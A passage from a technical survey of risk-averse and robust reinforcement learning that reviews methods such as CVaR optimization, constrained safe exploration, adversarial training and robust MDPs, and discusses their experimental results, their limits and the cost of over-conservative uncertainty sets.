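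The clearest test was a maze with a short route and a safe detour about twice as long. A guard is on the short route in 20% of runs, and a robot that meets it loses 32 points on average. Mead and colleagues trained each method six times with $\alpha=0.05$. One method combined the worst-run gradient with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

| Method | Took the safe detour | Took the guarded shortcut | Never learned to reach the goal |
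|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CVaR gradient with PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In a simpler maze, the PPO version also found the detour every time but took about twice as many steps to learn it. In a betting game with six bets and an 80% chance of winning each, staking everything each time gives the best average but loses everything in 74% of games. The plain gradient learned to bet nothing, although moderate bets give a better result even in the worst fifth of games. In a route-finding task for a car, return capping and the PPO version performed about equally well, but that comparison leaves out two of the eight PPO runs, which never learned to reach the goal.

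How well return capping works depends heavily on the minimum cap. In both mazes, the robot took the shortcut when the minimum was set to the theoretically correct value, because it found that simple route first and stopped exploring. A much lower minimum worked better. But in the landing game a low minimum gave inconsistent results, so Mead and colleagues had to use the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy instead, which took another 400,000 simulated steps to learn. A designer would probably have to try several values for a new task.

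### Predicting the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning avoids discarding runs by predicting every quantile of the return. In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) trained a network that takes the state and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and predicts the return at quantile $\tau$ for each action. Its training target is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. At $\tau=0.1$, an overestimate is penalized nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the prediction settles near the value that only a tenth of returns fall below.

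To act cautiously, the system estimates each action's CVaR by averaging its predictions over random values of $\tau$ between 0 and $\alpha$, then picks the action with the highest estimate. On 57 Atari video games, the method scored well above its immediate predecessor and nearly matched Rainbow, the leading system at the time. These scores show that such networks train well on image-based tasks. But because the scores measure average performance, they don't show whether the lowest quantiles are accurate, and these are the hardest to learn because few samples fall there.

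A cautious learner also has trouble exploring, because it tends to avoid actions that look risky and so never finds out whether they are safe. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by using optimistic estimates for rarely tried actions. If the system has tried an action $n$ times in some state, the method moves a probability of about $c/\sqrt n$, where $c$ is a constant, from the worst returns to the best possible one. The adjustment shrinks as the system tries the action more often in that state.

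They tested this at $\alpha=0.25$ on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, an open-source version of one that US regulators accept in place of certain pre-clinical trials. The system chose insulin doses after meals, and the researchers added random errors to the size and timing of each dose. They tuned the method on one simulated adult and tested it on three others. During learning, blood sugar became dangerously high or low in 4.2%, 1.4% and 1.7% of episodes, compared with 11.2%, 2.3% and 3.3% when the system explored by choosing random actions. The results are encouraging for patients who differ from the one used for tuning, but even 1.4% would be a high rate of severe episodes for a real patient.

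### Why choosing the best CVaR at each step fails

The systems built by Dabney and colleagues and by Keramati and colleagues choose the action with the best CVaR for the rest of the run. Luo and colleagues explain that Lim and Malik found counterexamples in 2022 in which this rule optimizes neither static nor nested CVaR.

In the cargo example, the rule fails to optimize static CVaR because it selects the road after damage, which gives the whole run a CVaR of −10 when −9 is possible. The rule also fails to optimize nested CVaR when a robot must commit either to crossing the ten bridges in a row or to taking a detour worth 0. It values the bridges at 27 and so chooses them, but their nested CVaR is −50, which makes the detour the better choice under that measure.

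Lim and Malik's correction applies an older method, tracking the reward received so far, to distributional learning. After each reward $R$, the target $k$ becomes $(k-R)/\gamma$ for the rest of the run, and the system picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the new target. With the right initial target, the robot with damaged cargo correctly crosses the bridge.

The correction has worked less well in practice. If a unique policy has the best CVaR, the procedure will keep that policy once it finds it, but there is no general account of how it behaves before then. In tests by Luo and colleagues, neither the greedy rule nor the correction learned a reasonable policy for the landing game at $\alpha=0.1$, and both generally did poorly on the simulated robots. The robot tests are weaker evidence against the correction, because Lim and Malik hadn't designed it for continuous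 controls and Luo and colleagues had to adapt it. Keramati and colleagues accepted that their rule could be suboptimal, but kept it because it was simple and still achieved a high CVaR in their experiments.

The equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary suggests another way to train. In *ACREL*, Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) used a second network as the adversary. It starts each run with a budget of $1/\alpha$ and changes the probabilities of the next states. After each step, the algorithm divides the remaining budget by the factor the adversary applied to the state that occurred. One network raises an ordinary average and the other lowers it, so standard algorithms can train both. Godbout and colleagues proved that the policy at an equilibrium of this game has the best CVaR, and their method matched a leading CVaR baseline in tests.

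However, some of these games have no equilibrium. In the example with states A and B that refuted the earlier dynamic program, the robot can guarantee only 0 if it commits first, but it can get at least 4 if the adversary commits first. The adversary also needs to know the transition probabilities, so the theory applies only to simulators that make them available.

### Limits on average cost

Many designers prefer setting a limit on harm to building caution into the reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argued that this should be the standard approach, partly because too large a penalty in the reward can prevent a system from learning anything. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, gives a simulated robot separate signals for reward and cost. The cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction, such as touching a fragile vase. Safety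 Gym has 18 environments with constraints, combining three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The layout changes every episode so that the robot can't memorize a safe path.

The constraint in their experiments applies to the average total cost per episode. The most successful algorithms enforce it by penalizing cost and increasing the penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit, much as the Mars landing planner did. Across the 18 environments, PPO with such a penalty had only 2.6% of the excess cost of unconstrained PPO, but only 24% of its return. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that tries to satisfy the limit at every update, kept 78% of the return but had 59% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues mentioned chance constraints and CVaR constraints as possible extensions. Three years later, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement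 learning with a distributional safety critic*, described limits on expected cost as "becoming standard practice".

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still exceed that limit in many individual runs. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot has two chances to move, and each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit on total cost is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 each time has an average total cost of 1.8, which satisfies the limit, but 81% of its runs exceed it with a cost of 2.

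### Limits on the worst costs

The worst-case soft actor-critic, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits the CVaR of the cost instead. One network estimates the mean $Q$ of the future cost and another its variance $V$. If the cost has a Gaussian distribution, its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs is

$$Q+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt V,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. This is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean for $\alpha=0.1$, 0.8 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.2 for $\alpha=0.9$. The algorithm raises the price of cost whenever the result exceeds the limit.

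Each version was trained three times, for three million steps each, in a simple navigation task with one fixed hazard. The policies were then tested on 300 runs. Each step inside the hazard counted as 1 toward a limit of 15.

| Training | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth of runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
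| Limit on CVaR, $\alpha=0.9$ | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Limit on CVaR, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Limit on CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on average cost kept the average within bounds, but the worst tenth of runs had more than twice the cost they had with no limit. These runs averaged 141.8, or about 140 steps in the hazard, so they contributed 14.2 to the overall average, which was nearly all of it. A typical run had almost no cost. With a CVaR limit at $\alpha=0.1$, the worst tenth averaged 14.3, just within the limit, but the return was the lowest in the table.

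The version with $\alpha=0.9$ adds only a fifth of a standard deviation to the average cost, yet it had a higher return and a much lower cost than the version that limits the average alone. Some of that difference may be luck, because each version had only three training runs. The costs are also far from Gaussian. If a tenth of runs cost 14.3 and the rest cost nothing, the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of about 9 at $\alpha=0.1$ instead of the true 14.3, so a policy could appear to be well within the limit when it was almost over it. The limit also applies at each step only to the cost still to come, so a robot that has already spent time in the hazard gets a full allowance for the rest of the run.

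The 2024 algorithm ConstrainedZero applies deep learning to a chance constraint in problems with hidden states. A neural network estimates the probability of failure from the agent's belief about the hidden state, and a tree search uses that estimate to avoid actions that are too risky. The tests covered simulated aircraft collision avoidance and planning the underground storage of carbon dioxide. The planner RAO\* calculates the same kind of risk from a known model. A learned estimate is much quicker to use during a search, but it can be wrong in situations that were rare in training.

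### Rare failures and real machines

Apart from the Atari games, most of these tasks are small for deep learning. Luo and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of at most 256 units each, and the state in the mazes is just the robot's position. Size may not be the main obstacle, though, since the plain CVaR gradient failed in a maze with 36 cells but succeeded in balancing a simulated pendulum. Success depended more on whether the returns of bad runs differed enough for the system to learn how to improve.

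The risk levels are also mild. The experiments by Luo, Mead, Keramati, Yang and their colleagues all used an $\alpha$ of 0.05 or more, so they trained systems to improve the worst 5% of runs or a larger share. The air-taxi planner had to keep the chance of entering a no-fly zone below 0.01%. At $\alpha=0.0001$, a batch would need 50,000 runs for the CVaR gradient to use five of them. Luo and colleagues used batches of 15 runs in some of their simulated-robot experiments.

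Checking the finished policy takes many runs too. If a system completes 300 test runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.01%, the same confidence requires about 30,000 runs without a failure. That may be practical in a fast simulator but usually isn't with a physical robot. Importance sampling can reduce the number considerably if the designers know which conditions cause failures and can reproduce them, but it doesn't help with causes that the simulator leaves out.

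Nearly all of the evidence, including the medical results, comes from simulation. One exception is a project on four-legged walking by Schneider and colleagues, which Mead and colleagues cite as an example of distributional learning with dynamic CVaR. Schneider's team trained the policies in simulation and then ran them on a real robot, ANYmal, in 2024. The robot became more or less cautious as they changed the risk setting, which is good evidence that a learned attitude to risk can carry over to hardware. The demonstration is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because one robot completes far too few runs to measure them.

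## Whether worst-case planning works with deep reinforcement learning

A policy trained in simulation can fail on a real machine without any bad luck, simply because the machine is heavier or slower to respond than the simulator assumed. Robust MDPs address this by replacing the average in the Bellman equation with the lowest average that any model in the uncertainty set gives:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]\Big].$$

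Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ contains the next-state distributions that the planner treats as possible after action $a$ in state $s$. If the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, repeated updates converge to the correct values. These updates are practical for a problem with a few hundred states. For a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds are continuous, the minimum over $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is hard to compute and even harder to learn.

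### Why the minimum is hard to learn

For every state and action, the learner would have to find the adversary's worst-case distribution over infinitely many next states. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the learner would also have to do this using samples only from the nominal model, meaning the simulator or the recorded data used for training. Those samples don't show what would happen under the other models the adversary could choose.

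Ordinary reinforcement learning can update from one observed next state because the errors average out over many updates, but errors in a minimum don't average out. The shortcut of sampling several next states and using the lowest value is far too pessimistic, according to Kim and Sreenath (2026) in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They limit the adversary by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Putting all the probability on one of $m$ equally likely samples takes a divergence of $\log m$, which is about 2.3 for 10 samples and 6.9 for 1,000. The shortcut therefore gets more pessimistic as the number of samples grows, even though the uncertainty set stays the same.

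*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains another problem, which comes from approximating the values. Each exact robust update shrinks the largest error across all states, but fitting a function to the updated values minimizes the average squared error, which can increase the largest error. Alternating the two steps can make the values diverge, even with a linear function rather than a neural network. An earlier proof ruled this out by assuming that no model in the set makes any next state more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as the nominal model does. At $\gamma=0.99$, if the nominal model gives a 10% chance of falling from a bridge, no model in the set can give more than about 10.1%, so the guarantee covers hardly any model error.

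For finite problems, the amount of computation depends on the shape of the set of possible models. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a robust policy gradient takes about as much computation as an ordinary one when the set is a ball around the nominal model, because the worst model then has a simple form. For other convex sets that are rectangular in states and actions, standard methods take longer by a factor of roughly the number of states squared, or 10,000 for 100 states. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard.

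### Adversaries that can move the robot anywhere

The uncertainty sets that are easiest to compute with are often physically unrealistic. In one version of the ball, the worst model moves some probability from the best state in the whole problem to the worst one, even if the robot could not get there in one step. Hwang and Hong (2023) object in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one.

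Such a set can reverse the robot's choice at the river. Suppose the adversary may move up to 15 percentage points of probability after any action. On the bridge, this raises the chance of a fall from 10% to 25% and lowers the average return to 2.5. But the adversary can also put a robot that takes the road into the river 15% of the time, which lowers the road's average return to 1.25. The robust planner therefore crosses the bridge, although it took the road when the road was safe in every model in the set.

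A popular alternative lets the adversary replace a fraction $R$ of every next-state distribution with any other distribution. The adversary always puts that fraction on the lowest-value state in the problem. This adds the same constant to the value of every action in every state, so it can't affect which action is best. Without the constant, the equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$ instead of $\gamma$, so the supposedly robust policy is only more short-sighted.

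Hwang and Hong restrict the adversary to neighbouring states, meaning those that some action can reach in the nominal model. The loss then depends on where the robot is, so the robot has a reason to avoid dangerous places. But the uncertainty set no longer covers events that the nominal model rules out. To estimate the worst neighbour in a continuous problem, they train a second, pessimistic agent on samples from the ordinary training environment. Their algorithms earned higher rewards than standard and earlier robust ones when the test environment differed from the training one.

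### Training an opponent

Pinto and colleagues avoided the minimum over distributions in 2017 with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). They trained a second network to disturb the simulator, for example by pushing on the foot of a hopping robot. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the agent to raise its return against the current adversary.
2. Update the adversary to lower the return of the current agent.

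The limit on the force serves as the uncertainty set, and the simulator's physics prevents impossible jumps. In simulation, the resulting policies performed better under changed masses and friction than policies from standard training.

However, both networks improve in small steps, so they can stop improving at a point that isn't a solution of the game. The agent may also learn to resist only the adversary it trained with, so a later method trains it against a population of adversaries. In *RRLS*, a benchmark of six simulated control tasks, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) still chose two-player methods that can sample from the whole uncertainty set. They note that methods that train only on the nominal model have a firmer mathematical basis but perform worse because they can't learn from any other model.

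The adversary can also choose the simulator's parameters, such as masses and friction, instead of applying forces. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M2TD3, which trains a network to estimate the return from a state, an action and a set of parameters. It then changes the policy to raise this estimate and the parameters to lower it. A single search for the worst parameters can get stuck, for instance at a very light robot when a very heavy one would be worse, so M2TD3 keeps several candidates. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. Across 19 simulated tasks, M2TD3's worst-case performance was competitive with or better than that of several alternatives. The parameters stay fixed during each episode, which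 is realistic for a robot whose mass was measured wrongly.

### The worst of a few simulators

A designer can also make the set so small that finding the minimum is trivial. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, did this with MPO, a standard actor–critic algorithm. The robot acts in the nominal simulator. For each update, three versions of the simulator, with three different pole lengths for example, calculate the next state from the same starting state and action. The algorithm then uses the lowest of the three estimated values in its training target:

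$$r+\gamma\min_{k=1,2,3}Q(s'_k,a'_k).$$

This approach needs a simulator that can replay the same step under different physics. It also lets the adversary change the pole's length at every step, although a real pole's length stays fixed.

Each version had five training runs of 30,000 episodes and was tested on three physical settings it hadn't seen. The robust version beat the ordinary one in all nine domains. A version that averaged over the three models instead of taking the minimum beat the ordinary one in eight domains but didn't outperform the robust one. Two further comparisons used the domains of balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. In both, the robust version still beat the ordinary one when the ordinary one had three times as much training, and it clearly beat domain randomization over the same three models.

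The comparison with domain randomization is narrow, because averaging over three models provides little variety in training. The tests also favoured taking the minimum over models. Pendulum training used arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, while one set of tests used arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. The longest training arm was probably the hardest and was also the closest to the test lengths. Performance improved when Mankowitz and colleagues moved the longest training arm closer to those lengths, so the choice of models mattered as well as the minimum over them.

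### Learning the worst case from recorded data

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), the method that Panaganti and colleagues proposed, is the most direct attempt to learn the robust Bellman equation with networks. It needs only recorded data from the nominal model. The adversary can move a probability of up to $\rho$ after every action, and the method assumes a fail state, such as a fallen robot that can't get up, with a value of zero and no state worse. The inner minimum then has an equivalent form, called its dual:

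$$\min_{p}\mathbb E_p[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{(1-\rho)\,\eta-\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[(\eta-V(s'))^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $\hat p$ is the nominal model. This is $1-\rho$ times the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR at level $1-\rho$. The worst model takes a probability of $\rho$ away from the best next states and gives it to the fail state, so only the worst fraction $1-\rho$ of the original outcomes still counts.

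The expectation is now under the nominal model, so recorded transitions can estimate it. The best $\eta$ differs for every state and action, but a single network $g(s,a)$ can learn all of them. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train $g$ on the recorded transitions to maximize the expression in braces.
2. Use $g$ to calculate a robust target, $r+\gamma\big[(1-\rho)\,g(s,a)-(g(s,a)-V(s'))^+\big]$, for each transition.
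3. Train the value network to predict these targets.

Panaganti and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is close to the best robust one if the data cover everything that any policy might do in the nominal model, and if the function classes can represent the quantities involved. These conditions are hard to check for a neural network.

Panaganti and colleagues trained RFQI and its non-robust counterpart, FQI, on the same data and then changed the simulator. A hopper with a much stiffer foot joint scored about 3,200 with RFQI and 1,400 with FQI. After a 30% change in joint damping, the scores were about 3,000 and 1,400. When the half-cheetah's joint stiffness changed by more than half, RFQI still scored about 5,500, while FQI dropped to 4,300. But the two methods performed about equally well under four other kinds of change, two on each robot. The researchers suspect that the data contained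 too little information about the parameters changed in those four tests. On a cart-and-pole task, RFQI did about as well as a method that trained on several models and averaged over them.

RFQI's gains may come more from a shorter planning horizon than from preparation for stiff joints or stronger damping, which its set of models doesn't describe. The physics simulator in the robot tests always produces the same next state from a given state and action. Under the worst model in the set, the robot reaches that state with probability $1-\rho$ and the fail state otherwise, so the exact update is an ordinary one with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$. For the hopper, the best setting was $\rho=0.5$, which cuts the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.495. At that rate, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. The trained networks only approximate this update, however,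 and the approximation may itself have helped.

### A learned model that turns pessimistic

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, also started from recorded data but used them to train a model of the environment. To stop the policy from exploiting errors in this model, RAMBO makes the model itself the adversary:

1. Fit several networks to predict the next state and reward in the recorded data.
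2. Simulate short runs of two or five steps from recorded states, and train the policy on both real and simulated data.
3. Change the model so that the policy's value falls, while penalizing it for predicting the recorded transitions badly.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

The penalty keeps the model accurate where there are data. Elsewhere little constrains it, so it becomes pessimistic where outcomes are uncertain. By the theorem behind the method, the policy's value under the worst model in the set is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The practical algorithm gives a fixed weight to lowering the policy's value instead of requiring the model to stay within the set, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

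On 12 standard datasets from three simulated robots, RAMBO scored a normalized total of 826, compared with 694 without the adversarial step and 773 for the best earlier method. These figures use the best of three settings for each dataset, chosen by testing in the environment. Choosing the settings from training data alone gave 786. On some datasets, the best setting had no adversary. On six maze tasks, RAMBO scored 67 in total, compared with 378 for a method without a learned model.

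RAMBO tests robustness to incomplete knowledge of the environment rather than to changes in it, because the recorded data come from the same environment that the policy later runs in. Its results show that training against an adversary can limit errors in a learned model, but they do not show whether the policy would cope with a change such as a heavier robot.

### Comparisons since 2025

The early experiments are hard to compare because they used different tasks, changes and baselines. Robust Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, addressed this with more than 60 tasks, along with disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment. It found significant weaknesses in both standard and robust algorithms.

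In a smaller test, Kim and Sreenath compared five methods on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a flexible cable. One was ordinary PPO. Another was EPOpt, which trains on the worst runs across many simulators. Their own method, RAPO, uses a dual formula for an adversary with a KL budget of $\epsilon$:

$$\min_p\mathbb E_p[V]=\max_{\eta}\Big\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V(s')}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\}.$$

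The corresponding worst-case model weights each next state by $e^{-\eta V(s')}$, which emphasizes low-value states without ignoring the others. A network predicts a suitable $\eta$ for each state. RAPO also draws more training samples from simulators in which the current policy does badly, within a limit on how far the sampling may depart from the original distribution. The test doubled the maximum payload mass and cable length used in training, as well as the range of random disturbances.

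| Method | Tracking error, familiar conditions | Tracking error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO gave up almost no accuracy in familiar conditions, while RARL and EPOpt gave up more and still crashed more often than domain randomization. The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look better. Kim and Sreenath report that the crash rates are based on 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't produce rates of 12% or 16%, so the rates may be averages over several batches. If RAPO flew only 20 times without crashing, its true crash rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. The evidence for RAPO's lead in accuracy is stronger than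 the evidence that it crashes less often than domain randomization.

*RobustRLlib* (2026) compares standard and robust algorithms on a shared benchmark with four levels of change to the environment. The robust algorithms had higher normalized scores at every level, but both kinds did worse as the changes became stronger.

*RobustRLlib* attributes that lead to both the robust methods and the learning algorithms they build on, some of which are stronger than others. Methods that explicitly model changes in the dynamics were more robust to such changes. Some disturb the simulator during training, while others learn a model of the environment from recorded data and train on the runs it generates.

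### How much of the theory survived

The main benefit of worst-case planning in theory is a guaranteed minimum return for every model in the set, but the deep learning methods mostly lack this guarantee. RARL and M2TD3 search for the worst case but can miss it. Robust MPO checks only three models. RFQI has a theorem, but its conditions are hard to verify, and for the simulated robots its uncertainty set mainly shortens the planning horizon. A designer can use any of these methods to train a policy, but none of them guarantees how the policy will behave.

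Rectangular sets have also lost much of their justification. They made dynamic programming possible, but they allow the physics to change at every step, while in most tests and for many real modeling errors it stays fixed for a whole episode. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that fixing the dynamics for each episode tests a weaker form of uncertainty than the rectangular model assumes. A planner built to expect new physics at every step also gains nothing by learning which version it faces, whereas a policy with memory can learn this under domain randomization.

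Concentrating training on models where the current policy does badly has worked better, provided that something limits the adversary. When Kim and Sreenath removed either of RAPO's two adversarial components, a simulated walker became less robust to changes outside its training range. Removing both, which left ordinary PPO on uniformly drawn simulators, reduced its robustness further. RAMBO's penalty on bad predictions limits its adversary in a similar way. A soft minimum over plausible simulators seems to be the most useful part of the theory in practice, though it has been tested on far fewer tasks than domain randomization.

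Newer theory is closer to what practitioners do. Li and colleagues build their uncertainty set from mixtures of a few simulators, much like the three models in robust MPO, and prove that their method converges for continuous states without the $1/\gamma$ restriction. The number of samples it needs grows with the required accuracy at about the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends the dual approach to a system that learns by interacting with its environment, with a guarantee that doesn't get worse as the number of states or actions grows.

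Continuous actions are still difficult. The method of Li and colleagues assumes a finite list of actions, but a robot's motors can apply any torque within a range. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that earlier provable methods fail in such cases because finding the best action is intractable. It proposes adjusting the policy gradually, as most deep learning methods do, but its theory covers linear functions rather than neural networks.

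## What excessive caution costs

A robust planner can choose badly even when its uncertainty set contains the true model. Suppose the bridge's true fall probability $p$ is 0.05, and the planner prepares for anything up to 0.25. The robot takes the road and earns the guaranteed 5, but the bridge would have returned 8.5 on average, so the robot gives up an average of 3.5 per trip. Researchers use the term over-conservatism for giving up return to guard against cases that are impossible or too unlikely to matter. If $p$ could only be 0.05 or 0.25, the road would have the better average only if the probability that $p = 0.25$ were above 58%.

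### Errors that can't happen together

An uncertainty set can be too cautious even if it has the right range for every single probability. Suppose a river splits around an island, and the robot has to cross both channels. Engineers know the river's total flow but not how it divides, and more water in one channel means less in the other. The fall probabilities are therefore $0.15+w$ and $0.15-w$, with $w$ unknown but between −0.10 and 0.10. If someone pulls the robot out after a fall, the two crossings return $20-30\times0.30=11$ on average whatever $w$ is. Taking two roads instead returns 10, so the robot should cross.

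A rectangular set, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state and action, can't represent the link between the channels. It includes the full range for each bridge, so the adversary sets both probabilities to 0.25 and the crossings appear to be worth only 5. The robust planner therefore takes the roads, losing a point on average to avoid a combination of bridge conditions that can't occur on this river. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) compare such a planner to a chess player who prepares for the worst in every position separately, even though some of those positions can't occur in the same game.

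Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to restore such links with factor-based sets. They write every row of transition probabilities as a mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^{i}_{sa}\,w_i(s').$$

The planner knows the weights $u^i_{sa}$, and the adversary chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own range. A change to one factor affects every state that depends on it. Goyal and Grand-Clement gave an efficient algorithm for finding the best robust policy over this kind of uncertainty set.

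The test problem is a machine that wears out through eight states, and the planner decides at each step whether to repair it. Returns in the table are scaled so that the best return under the nominal model is 100, and each probability can be wrong by at most $\tau$. With the rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities separately for each state.

| $\tau$ | Nominal policy, worst case in factor-based set | Nominal policy, worst case in rectangular set | Rectangular robust policy, nominal model | Rectangular robust policy, worst case |
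|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.40 | 91.74 | 99.28 | 91.90 |
| 0.07 | 92.21 | 88.56 | 98.53 | 89.09 |
| 0.09 | 90.04 | 85.46 | 97.81 | 86.62 |

At $\tau=0.09$, the rectangular robust policy scored 2.19 points lower than the nominal policy under the nominal model and 1.16 points higher in the worst case. The robust policy for the factor-based set was identical to the nominal policy, so it gave up nothing. On 10,000 random models with independent errors of up to 0.09, the factor-based policy averaged 97.6, compared with 95.8 for the rectangular robust policy.

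Much of the gap between the two sets probably comes from their sizes. The rectangular set allowed a total error of about $4.5\tau$ across the two actions in each state. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, the adversary can put all of that error on that action. Each factor could change by only about $3.2\tau$ in total. The adversary could therefore introduce about 40% more error in the rectangular set, and the nominal policy's worst-case losses were nearly 50% larger.

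A later theorem in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) supports this explanation. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, as they do for the machine, the links in a factor-based set don't change the worst case. A rectangular set with the same range for each state and action gives the same worst-case value. This is because the weights are never negative, so the worst choice of a factor for one state is also the worst for every other state that uses it.

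The two channels differ because $w=0.10$ is the worst value for the first bridge and the best for the second. Grand-Clément and colleagues also showed that, among convex and compact sets, only rectangular ones work with dynamic programming for all rewards. To use the link between the channels, a planner therefore needs another method, such as comparing whole plans. That is easy for two bridges but quickly becomes impractical in larger problems.

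### Regions larger than the guarantee needs

Designers often build an uncertainty set as a confidence region, which contains the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence. Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, point out that this is stricter than necessary, because a robust guarantee only requires the worst-case estimate of the return to be no higher than the true return, with the same confidence.

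A standard region contains every distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$\lVert p-\hat p\rVert_1\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed distribution, $n$ the number of observations of that action in that state, $S$ and $A$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of error. For a given precision, the number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, even if most differences between states don't matter.

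Suppose a robot that crosses the bridge safely ends up at one of 50 docks, all worth 10, and engineers have seen 40 falls in 400 crossings. The region has to allow for errors in how often the robot reaches each dock, although these errors don't affect the return. For this one action and $\delta=0.05$, the region lets the adversary raise the fall probability by 22 percentage points, which lowers the worst-case average return from crossing to 0.4. A similar bound on the fall probability alone allows an increase of only 6 points, so the worst-case average is 5.2 and the robot crosses.

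In a larger problem, the errors that matter depend on how valuable each next state is, and those values depend on the robust solution itself. Russel and Petrik's method therefore alternates between the two:

1. Use Bayes' rule to get a distribution over possible models, and calculate the value of each state in the average model.
2. Build a small set that gives a safe estimate for those values with high probability.
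3. Solve the robust problem for this set, which gives new values.
4. If the set isn't safe for the new values, enlarge it so that it covers both old and new ones, then solve again.

This loop may never finish, but the planner can stop and use an ordinary Bayesian region, which can still be much smaller than a distribution-free one. After four falls in forty crossings, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is 0.29 with a distribution-free method and 0.21 with a Bayesian calculation that starts with all values equally likely. Prior knowledge could lower the Bayesian bound further.

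Russel and Petrik tested the method on a model of an invasive species, where a land manager decides when to pay for control measures. The return that the method could guarantee fell short of the true best return by little more than half as much as with a Bayesian confidence region. The distribution-free region did worst. None of the robust methods ever overestimated the return, although the 95% target allowed them to do so in 5% of cases. Russel and Petrik attribute the remaining caution to dividing the permitted 5% among all states and actions, approximating the shape of each set, and using rectangular sets.

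Petrik and Russel developed the approach further in 2019. Derman and colleagues object that it takes too much computation for large problems and assumes that one fixed model produced all the data. Their alternative moves the centre of each region as new data arrive. It also estimates the variance $w$ of each action's robust value $\hat Q$ and picks the action with the highest

$$\hat Q+\zeta\sqrt{w},$$

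where $\zeta$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The variance estimate is large for rarely tried actions, so the system sometimes experiments with them, and it mostly makes the robust choice among familiar ones. In their experiments, a neural network version was less conservative than robust methods with fixed sets and adapted faster when the environment changed. But the method doesn't adjust the width of its regions, so a designer who makes them too wide at the start keeps that excess caution.

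### Bad luck at every step

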